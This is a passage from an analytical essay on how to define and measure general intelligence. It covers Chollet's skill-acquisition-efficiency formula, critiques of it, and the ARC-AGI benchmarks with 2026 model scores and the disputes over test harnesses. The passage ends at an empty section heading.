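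Tools and institutions can greatly extend what people can do without making human intelligence universal. It is harder to decide whether the gain belongs to the person. Someone who multiplies on paper uses it to store intermediate results, but still has to know what to do next. Someone who copies a chess program's moves isn't really playing chess, because the program chooses them. Institutions fall between these cases. At an aircraft manufacturer, for example, thousands of people can together build something that none of them could build alone.

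Hassabis and his critics often seem to be describing different agents. His evidence of generality includes science and the Boeing 747, which large groups produced with tools and written records. LeCun's evidence against it is the limits on what one person can search through in their head. Both can be right, since a society with libraries and computers has a much wider scope than an unaided adult. But an individual's ability to benefit from tools is also part of what makes human learning broad, even when the finished work is too much for any one person. A cat gains very little from pencil and paper, while a person who learns to write and calculate can use them for thousands of tasks.

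### Objections to definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues use their claim that people aren't general to reject most existing definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible and internally consistent, and to let researchers measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which Goldfeder and colleagues call inconsistent because adults aren't general. They consider OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

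The objection to Legg and Hutter confuses a scale with a target. No finite agent can reach the top of their scale, but finite agents can still have higher or lower scores on it. (The measure has other problems, above all the choice of reference machine.)

The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" means "without limits", which it rarely does in ordinary use. A hospital is called general if it treats most of the illnesses that people in its area get, even though it couldn't treat every conceivable illness. A definition of AGI based on human abilities therefore isn't contradictory, though it may be too narrow a goal, as Goldfeder and colleagues also argue.

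Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", avoids the word "general" but still requires a choice of tasks. It covers human tasks and useful tasks that humans can't do, and they propose to measure it by how fast a system learns. But a system may learn some tasks quickly and others slowly, so measuring its overall speed requires weighting the tasks, and they say they have not yet defined which tasks count as useful. Testers could time the system on a sample of tasks, but they could also test OpenAI's definition on a sample of jobs.

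### What is verbal and what is factual

LeCun, Hassabis and Chollet agree on most of the basic facts. All three accept that finite systems have to specialise to some degree, and none disputes that computers beat people at chess or that people have mastered skills their ancestors never needed. Whether to call human intelligence "general" despite its limits is mostly a question of what the word means. Much of the disagreement would disappear if each of them specified the tasks, the standard of performance, the time allowed for learning, and the agent, including any tools. For example, whether an adult with pencil and paper can learn to multiply ten-digit numbers correctly within a month doesn't depend on the definition of "general".

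The factual disagreement is about how quickly human learning gets worse as tasks become less familiar, and whether practice makes up the difference. Researchers could test this by extending the route experiments. They could have one group practice finding shortest trips for several weeks and another practice finding longest trips, with equal practice time and feedback, and then test both groups on new sets of points. They could repeat this, with and without paper, for other pairs of tasks that are equally hard for a computer but not equally familiar to people. Large gaps in performance between the paired tasks should remain after practice if people are specialists in the strong sense, while most gaps should shrink if human learning is broad.

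The evidence is mixed. In the prototype test described in the last section, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small artificial worlds with random patterns, as one would expect if human learning depends on familiar kinds of structure. The four-dimensional studies are evidence against this, since some people made real progress at tasks that ordinary life had not prepared them for. Neither kind of study compared familiar and unfamiliar tasks after equal amounts of practice.

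A machine could also provide direct evidence of a limit on human learning. Suppose a program found a reliable pattern in nature that trained people couldn't use to make predictions, even after long study with written explanations and ordinary tools. This would be much better evidence than a person losing to a machine at chess, especially if the pattern were simple enough for a short program to describe.

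## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet thinks a machine's skill is weak evidence of its intelligence, because a chess program can play well without having learned the game. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it then experiences into skill at new tasks.

### Two ways to buy skill

In the 1970s many researchers assumed that a program could not master chess without general abilities such as planning and learning, because people use those abilities to play. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, in 1997. Chollet points out that researchers learned how to build a chess program from this, but very little about human thought. Neither the program nor the methods behind it worked on anything except similar board games. Chollet would credit the intelligence to Deep Blue's engineers, who gave the program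 its skill by building knowledge into it.

Developers can also increase a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by giving the response stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table can master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Suppose a player has to slide a paddle to meet a ball that can land anywhere on a line 100 centimetres long. A table with an entry for every 10 centimetres misses by up to 5 centimetres, and one with an entry for every centimetre misses by at most half a centimetre. The second table plays far better, but it handles new situations in the same way, and both tables fail if the rules change so that the player has to avoid the ball.

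OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the more than 100 characters in the game. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a newer way to train skill into a model. A developer asks the model to invent puzzles of a certain type, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model needs little or no adaptation to solve a new one of the same type. This is harder to classify than the lookup table, because the model may also have become better at learning puzzles of that type. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls intelligence a "meta-skill", a skill at creating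 other skills. If that is right, developers can train some of the meta-skill into a model too, and testers have to find out how far it extends beyond the puzzles in training.

### Systems and skill programs

Chollet's formal definition separates the learner, called the intelligent system, from the skill program it produces for each task. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the trained network for one game is a skill program.

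During training, the task presents a situation, the system generates a skill program, and the program responds. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which the system uses to update itself. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is called the curriculum. When training ends, the system produces a final skill program, which then responds to new situations without further help from the system.

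Skill is the final program's average total score over all possible evaluations. The tester also chooses the level of skill that counts as solving the task. Intelligence in this scheme is a property of the system that made the program, not of the program itself.

### Generalization difficulty, built-in knowledge and experience

The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure what a system knows and what it has to learn. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S. H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T as input, so it measures how much of S is missing from T.

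Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation. Let T be the shortest program that gives the best possible responses to the training situations, and let L be the learner before training. In slightly simplified notation, the three quantities are:

GD = H(S | T, L) / H(S)

P = (H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S)

E = sum over training steps of (H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)) / H(S)

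GD is the generalization difficulty, P is the learner's built-in knowledge about the task, and E is its experience. Lₜ is the learner at step t, and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. If S is 100 binary digits long and a program still needs 50 digits to produce it from T and L, GD is 0.5. If L alone saves 20 of the 100 digits, P is 0.2.

Chollet first gives a version of GD that leaves out L, then adds L to account for what the developers built in. (His wording describes GD as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, and the rest of his argument fits the formula.)

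GD can be above zero because the simplest program that fits the training data may fail later. In Chollet's example, the number −0.75 has the label "no" and 0.15 has the label "yes". A very short rule, answering "yes" only to positive numbers, fits both. It fails on the next number, −0.1, whose label is "yes". A longer program that stored both earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right. If the label of −0.1 had been "no", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. The example shows only that the simplest rule can discard information that turns out to matter.

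E counts only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the learner. Random noise adds nothing, and neither does repeating what the learner has already absorbed. If one learner absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps and another takes 100, the last 90 steps are meant to count only for the slower learner. The slower learner's E can exceed 1 because it may have to receive the same information several times.

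### The score, with an example

Chollet's score for a system is:

average over tasks in the scope of [value × skill × sum over curricula of (probability × GD / (P + E))]

The value of a task is the importance the tester gives to solving it, and skill here is the threshold. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold. If a system gets there under 80% of curricula, and GD / (P + E) is 0.5 for each of them, the sum is 0.4. The score therefore penalises unreliable learners. (A second version uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed threshold.)

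Here are three invented systems that always reach the threshold on one task, with value and skill both set to 1:

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

All three end up equally skilled. Y scores lower than X because it knew more of the solution at the start. Z started with the same knowledge as X but needed more experience.

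The formula also gives low scores to systems whose skill comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training data. A chess program that contains the whole solution has a P of about 1 and a GD of about 0, so it scores about 0. The lookup table has little built-in knowledge, but its training data cover almost every situation it will face. The simplest program that fits those data therefore also does well in the evaluation, so GD is again close to 0.

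### Why built-in knowledge counts twice

Adding T to what is available for free can't make S harder to produce, apart from a small constant. So H(S | T, L) is at most about H(S | L). Dividing both by H(S) gives:

GD ≤ 1 − P, apart from small constants

Y's GD therefore could not be more than 0.4. Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score by raising P in the denominator, and it also limits GD in the numerator. Experience does not limit GD in this way. X's E of 0.8 and GD of 0.5 add up to more than 1, which is possible because T leaves out some of the information in the training data.

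The second effect explains the whole difference between X and Y. Y has 0.4 more built-in knowledge than X and needs 0.4 less experience, so P + E is 1 for both and only GD differs. More generally, a system that ends its training with the shortest solution stored in full must have got all of it from built-in knowledge or experience, so its P + E is at least about 1. Its score on the task is then at most about 1 − P.

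Even so, Chollet recommends building into AI systems the basic assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space that he thinks people are born with. Without them, a system might need far more experience of human tasks to reach the threshold, or might never reach it, so including them can be worthwhile even though it increases P.

### Choices that affect the ranking

The tester has to choose a scope, and Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". The scope has to be the same for all the systems in a comparison. If each were judged only on the tasks it could learn, a system that learned a single task very efficiently might beat one that learned thousands. With a shared scope, each task a system can't learn counts as zero in its average.

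The task values act as weights, so changing them can reverse a ranking, as it did for agents A and B in the first section.

Rankings can also depend on the threshold. Chen objects that learning curves cross, because one student may learn the first 90% of the material quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly but learns the rest faster. Fixing a threshold settles which student did better at that level, but the first might be the more efficient learner at a threshold of 90% and the second at 99%.

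The reference machine affects every complexity in the formula. Suppose the shortest solution in the example is 100 binary digits long, and a different machine adds ten digits to every complexity. The extra digits cancel in the numerators of P and E, which are differences, but not in GD. X now scores 60/100, or 0.60, Y scores 40/100, or 0.40, and Z scores 60/160, or about 0.38. Y now ranks above Z, even though both systems are the same as before.

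*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), a dialogue between a computer scientist and a former student, gives a more extreme case. A task has a GD of 1/100 on one machine. On another machine, which adds a million digits to every complexity, the same task has a GD of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Changing the machine has turned one of the easiest possible tasks for generalization into one of the hardest. The student replies that one can still use a single machine, chosen to contain as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle.

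The same difficulty seriously undermined Legg and Hutter's score, which was meant to be the one correct measure for all agents. It is less serious for Chollet's definition, because he says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his isn't the "one true" definition. But he intends the scope and the values to reflect what people care about, and the choice of machine doesn't reflect that. A difference of a few digits between two systems' scores may result more from the choice of machine than from the systems themselves.

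### Whether anyone can calculate the score

The score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. File compression gives upper limits on complexity, but these are of little help with P or E. P and E are each a difference between two complexities, and the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true difference. The tester would also have to find the shortest program that solves each task. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formulas, and concludes that they work better as inspiration than as a literal foundation.

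Chollet concedes part of this. He thinks measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. If the systems also share a scope and a threshold, the one that needs less experience is more intelligent. An experimenter can make this comparison without calculating any complexities, for instance by giving each system the same few examples of each task.

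Other researchers have looked for versions they can calculate. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) proposes one that doesn't depend on the choice of model. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses small artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules. The experimenters control the difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to hold back from training, and can then measure how well a system generalizes. But most of the tests involve new cases of a familiar kind, and only the hardest level takes a small step towards anything broader.

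Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares definitions of AGI as standards for deciding publicly whether a system qualifies. Chollet's approach gets the top mark for being testable. This is compatible with Gurevich's objections because the mark is for the ARC-AGI puzzles that Chollet designed around the definition, which can be scored whether or not anyone can calculate GD. The puzzles and the formula therefore have to be judged separately. The approach also gets the top mark for generality and for its standard of comparison, and middling marks for its position on autonomy and its stability over time. Aguilera Briones thinks the strongest criticism is that the puzzles might measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

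When Gurevich asked for his opinion, Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, raised the more basic question of what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. A good answer would need evidence that systems which learn some unfamiliar tasks efficiently also tend to learn others efficiently. Chollet similarly says that a benchmark should come with evidence of how well it predicts success at real tasks.

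### Systems that have stopped learning

A system that can already do everything in the scope has almost nothing left to learn, so it scores close to zero, which sounds absurd if the system is an expert doctor.

Chollet intends this result because intelligence, on his definition, has to involve learning, and a system that starts with a skill hasn't shown that it can acquire one. The doctor would score close to zero on medicine but could still do well on unfamiliar tasks, while a diagnostic program that can't learn would score zero on both.

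Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, disagrees about the program. Ng imagines a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness that consistently solves a certain kind of problem, and counts it as intelligent in that domain even though it can't learn. On this view, Chollet measures a separate and important ability, that of moving from one set of skills to another. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, similarly argues that a trained system that has stopped learning still has some intelligence, even though its efficiency in acquiring knowledge is zero.

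Djordjevic proposes to measure capability and efficiency separately, and illustrates this with three simple agents. In each of eight training rounds, an agent sees two binary digits, one of which indicates the right action while the other is noise. The first agent learns to follow the useful digit, the second memorises the right action for all four combinations, and the third memorises only the noise. The first two have perfect scores in training, while the third is right half the time. Across 1,000 test environments with varying amounts of noise, the first succeeds in all of them, the second in 54% and the third in practically none. A test of finished systems can therefore distinguish a rule from a memorised table if it includes conditions that were not in the training.

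The dispute is largely about which of the two abilities should be called "intelligence". Chen thinks Chollet's definition conflicts with ordinary usage. Studies find that children learn better than adults, so under Chollet's definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. Ordinary usage seems less decisive than that, since we also call children bright because they learn quickly. Reporting both measures would avoid the problem, but it would not produce the single ranking that Chen wants.

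It is harder to say when learning has stopped in a language model. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, but it can still pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet described language models as a "big interpolative memory", which suggests that they have finished learning. Under his formalism, a fixed model could count as a skill program for the task of continuing text, because a skill program can have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task. It could equally count as an intelligent system for which each prompt is a new curriculum.

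### Whether pretraining is knowledge or experience

A language model learns from a large body of text before anyone gives it a particular task. In the formula, this pretraining counts as built-in knowledge if the learner is the finished model, and as experience if the learner is the untrained network.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose pretraining supplies 60% of what a model needs for a task, and the examples in its prompt supply the other 40%. If training begins with the prompt, P is 0.6 and E is 0.4, as for system Y, so the score can't exceed about 0.4. If training begins with the untrained network, P is close to 0 and E is about 1, so the limit rises to about 1, which is 2.5 times as high for the same model with the same final skill. The actual score might be low, though, because a program that fits all the pretraining text may already supply much of the solution.

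Chollet's formalism suggests the first option. For simplicity, it assumes that a system brings only its built-in knowledge to a task, although he says it could be extended to lifelong learning. Some later work does the same, such as *PotARCin* (2026), which studies how models learn the rules of visual puzzles and counts only the worked examples in each puzzle as experience. Every model therefore has the same counted experience, even though their pretraining may have been very different.

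Comparing models with people doesn't settle whether pretraining counts as built-in knowledge. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) contrasts ordinary language models, which start with no assumptions about language, with children, whose assumptions about what any language can be like come from evolution and experience. The paper describes a model that was given such assumptions by pretraining on artificial sequences, each from a newly invented "language". The training data contained no natural-language text, yet the model learned to predict natural language from the text in its prompt. This pretraining did roughly what evolution did for the child. If a child's inheritance counts as built-in knowledge, it seems consistent to count this pretraining the same way. An adult's schooling would then also count as built-in when the adult starts a new task.

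One way around the question is to test systems with no pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a program that starts with random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Its design still contains some built-in assumptions, but it has no earlier training to classify. Chollet and colleagues argue that the leading commercial models' ability to reason still depends on how well their training data covered the subject, and they call for methods that separate knowledge from reasoning. Without such methods, anyone comparing systems fairly has to state what each one had seen before the test, and developers often don't publish this.

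### Computation

Using more information lowers a system's score, but using more computation does not. Chollet and colleagues report that one version of Google's Gemini 3 solved a puzzle with 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while another used 138,000 on the same puzzle. If both started with the same knowledge and saw the same examples, they would be equally efficient under the formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that some with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

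Ignoring computation also weakens the penalty for slow learning. Suppose the first ten examples in a curriculum contain everything relevant to the solution, and a system stores every example it sees but needs 100 to reach the threshold. After ten steps, a program could in principle work out the solution from what the system has stored, however long that took. The other 90 examples therefore add almost nothing to E, which is about the same as for a system that mastered the task after ten. The longer curriculum may lower the slower system's GD, but slow learning raises E only if a system fails to retain what it sees.

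Chollet deliberately left computation out of his formula because he thought in 2019 that efficiency with information was the most useful target for research. He lists computing, time, energy and risk as factors others could add. *ARC-AGI-3* combines several of these by counting the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game, so blind trial and error lowers its score. But it doesn't count reasoning between actions, so a system that thinks for a day before each move gets the same score as one that thinks for a second and makes the same moves.

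If the measure also penalized computation, someone would have to decide how many hours of computing are worth one fewer training example. A laboratory with few patients to study would answer differently from a company with a large electricity bill, and the ranking would depend on this choice too.

### When the source of a skill doesn't matter

Someone who wants a translation usually doesn't care how the translator learned the language. Chollet agrees that a skill test is the right one when the task is the whole goal. In a February 2024 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he wrote, "You don't need intelligence to achieve usefulness across a set of known, fixed scenarios." Chen worries that a definition based on learning efficiency could draw effort away from highly accurate models that people need now. That is a reason to keep measuring skill, which Chollet's definition allows.

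For some purposes, skill is also the better basis for a definition. *From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all the tasks that interest people, regardless of how a system acquired it. Some people complain that demanding definitions exclude systems that already do most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones thinks the complaint has merit, but as an argument for choosing a different definition, and thinks people who make it should say what they want the definition for. A definition meant to settle whether AGI has arrived should be hard to satisfy by accident, while one meant to trigger safety measures should apply early, even if that causes some false alarms.

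A risk assessor who used only Chollet's score could miss serious dangers. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous to the hospital whether it learned from ten examples or ten million. Learning efficiency matters more for dangers that nobody has tested for. Suppose two models both fail a test of some dangerous skill, but one could learn the skill from a short manual while the other would need months of special training. The first model could become dangerous as soon as someone gave it the manual, and the test would not reveal this difference.

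## What the ARC-AGI tests measured

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, but the puzzles he published with it in 2019 allow a rougher comparison of how people and machines handle unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now calls this set ARC-AGI-1 and has added two harder tests. The leading models scored below 1% on the newest, ARC-AGI-3, when it came out in March 2026, but by November one of them had scored 100%. Models may have become much better at learning in those eight months, or their developers may have trained them on similar tasks.

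### Grid puzzles and Core Knowledge

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

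2 0 0     0 0 0      0 3 0     0 0 0      5 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 3 0      2 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 0      0 4 0     0 4 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Most people would let every coloured cell fall until the floor or another cell stops it, so the 2 lands in the bottom left corner with the 5 on top of it. But the examples also fit a rule that only cells in the top row fall. Under that rule nothing moves, because the 2 blocks the 5. The solver needs an inductive bias to choose between the two rules, and people have one that comes from a world in which unsupported things fall.

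The designers try to use only Core Knowledge, psychologists' term for basic assumptions about the world that people seem to have from infancy. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* lists four kinds of assumption: that objects persist, move and collide; that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides; that things fall and bounce; and that some objects act on purpose. The games in ARC-AGI-3 contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go".

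Limiting the puzzles to Core Knowledge follows Chollet's advice to compare systems that start with similar knowledge, but it doesn't limit what a system already knows. A model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training, while most people have seen none.

Developers can also write Core Knowledge into a program by hand. Case and Danger did this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* with AlexNot, which has no neural network. AlexNot uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search for short programs that fit a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Much of the credit for that score belongs to the people who wrote the detectors, just as much of the credit for Deep Blue's performance belongs to its engineers.

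### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next four years but made little progress on the test. Models that answer without reasoning first still did badly in March 2026.

Progress came from systems that adapt during the test. One method is test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that with such methods the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the breakthrough among general language models.

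ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used puzzles that combine several rules or steps. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among the designers' goals. People took about 300 seconds on the average puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, using a fairly small model, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training.

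Scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on each in July 2026 (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted that month by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85% (Gerer, 2026, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release for the winning team).

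### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and on each move can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what the goal is. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

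In a game called cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to realise that the picture in the top left corner is the target, and that copying it means lining up the container before dipping it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but never combined the two discoveries. In another game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decided it might be playing Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

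Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for the competition, where entries run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

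The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if a program that solves both was at most half as long as the two separate programs combined. This check applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity in practice, but it's lenient. Two games that each need a 100-line program would pass if a 120-line program solved both, even though the separate programs would have 80 lines in common.

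Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. For many games, six or more people did. ARC Prize's report that humans can solve 100% of the games describes the group, and a typical person might well fail some of them. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, but the two-in-ten rule does not guarantee this.

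### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it uses:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. An agent that doesn't finish the level earns nothing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that at launch, the human figure came from the second-best of the ten testers and no level could score above 100%. A revision in April changed the human figure to the median among those who finished the level, and raised the cap on the ratio from 1 to 1.15 to allow some credit for beating people. The revised report's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which gives 132%. A whole game still can't score above 100%.

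Squaring the ratio penalises blind search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no training that maps the screens it has reached and systematically tries actions it hasn't tried yet. On six games from an early preview of the test, it passed a median of 30 out of 52 levels. If the score were simply the number of levels passed, this program would do well despite learning very little.

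Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels but always takes twice as many actions as people do scores only 25%, even though it completes more levels. ARC Prize has reasons for scoring this way, but other scoring rules are possible, just as other weights were possible for agents A and B in the first section.

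Small changes in the rules can also affect the order of models. In The Decoder's launch figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 has 0.25%. In the April report, Opus 4.6 leads, 0.50% to 0.40%. Rerunning the models may account for part of the change, and differences between such low scores mean very little.

### Eight months of scores

These are the main results for general-purpose models. The last column gives scores from runs in which the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

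| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November and December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with the others, because the competition uses a different set of hidden games and limits how much computing power entries can use.

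Scores started low partly because the foundation picks tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so each new version begins with a wide gap between the two. In July, as Alberto points out, GPT-5.6 was good enough at mathematics to explore open problems, yet it scored 7.8% on games that most people could work out. Anyone relying on ARC-AGI-3 alone would have greatly underrated the model, but the test did reveal a real weakness that its mathematics results didn't show. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test the ability to invent new ideas and is planned for early 2027.

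### Memory and the harness

The two columns of the table differ because of the harness, the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model's reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself, but its private reasoning does not. OpenAI objected to this in the summer, after Opus 5 took the record. It reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own programming interface, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, which put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

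Chollet largely accepted the objection. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but he thought general settings were fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports both the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and calls the setup that keeps a model's reasoning the "provider adapter".

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would probably play badly too, and we would blame their memory before their ability to learn. The standard set-up is more useful for comparing models with each other under the same conditions, although it presumably favours models that write good notes.

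*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes further and credits the 99.9% to the harness. Astra's two scores do differ by 37 points, but the adapter only preserves and condenses what the model has produced, so it can't supply the rules of a game. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved and scored 38.3%. If the two set-ups were about equally helpful, the change of model accounts for about 60 points. Both the model and the memory were necessary, and neither score is due to the model alone.

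A hand-built harness raises a different problem, because its builders may put their own understanding of the games into it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness built by a team at Duke University. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game, BP35, stayed at 0%. The foundation concludes that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen and don't transfer to new ones.

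The example is less clear than that. The Decoder calls TR87, the game where the harness succeeded, a known one, but *ARC-AGI-3* names the builders' three targets as ls20, ft09 and vc33. If TR87 was new to the builders, their harness transferred to one new game and failed on another. The harness's main feature was also fairly general, since it let the model run code to search the record of its own moves. The example does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so its score of 0% on TR87 without the harness wasn't caused by an inability to read the grids.

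Together, the disputes suggest that much of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from agents losing track of a long game. That is a real weakness, but a different one from being unable to work out a new rule.

### The case that models now learn efficiently

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure almost certainly comes from runs with the adapter, because a model that beat the median person that often would score far above 62.7%. The games were hidden, and the designers had checked that random moves would rarely complete any level except an introductory one. Astra therefore needed either a way to infer the rules from a few observations or prior knowledge of them.

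ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan ahead. This is much closer to what the designers wanted to test than GPT-5.5's guess about Breakout.

More reasoning also raised Astra's score in the standard set-up, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the highest setting. If Astra had simply recalled the solutions, extra reasoning should have made less difference. The highest setting also cost less overall, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards.

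Chollet seems to have expected to interpret such a result this way. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said soon after the launch that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI.

Astra used fewer actions than people did, but the comparison is somewhat generous to it. Testers earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished, and nothing extra for using few actions. They had little reason to ponder every move, and those who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. Astra could reason at any length without hurting its score, because only actions count. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Testers got through about nine games in a session and earned at most about $21 a game.

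The actions matter more for Chollet's purposes because each one gives the player new information about the game. By that standard, Astra learned from less information than most people did, unless it already had some of it before the game began.

### The case that training on similar tasks produced the scores

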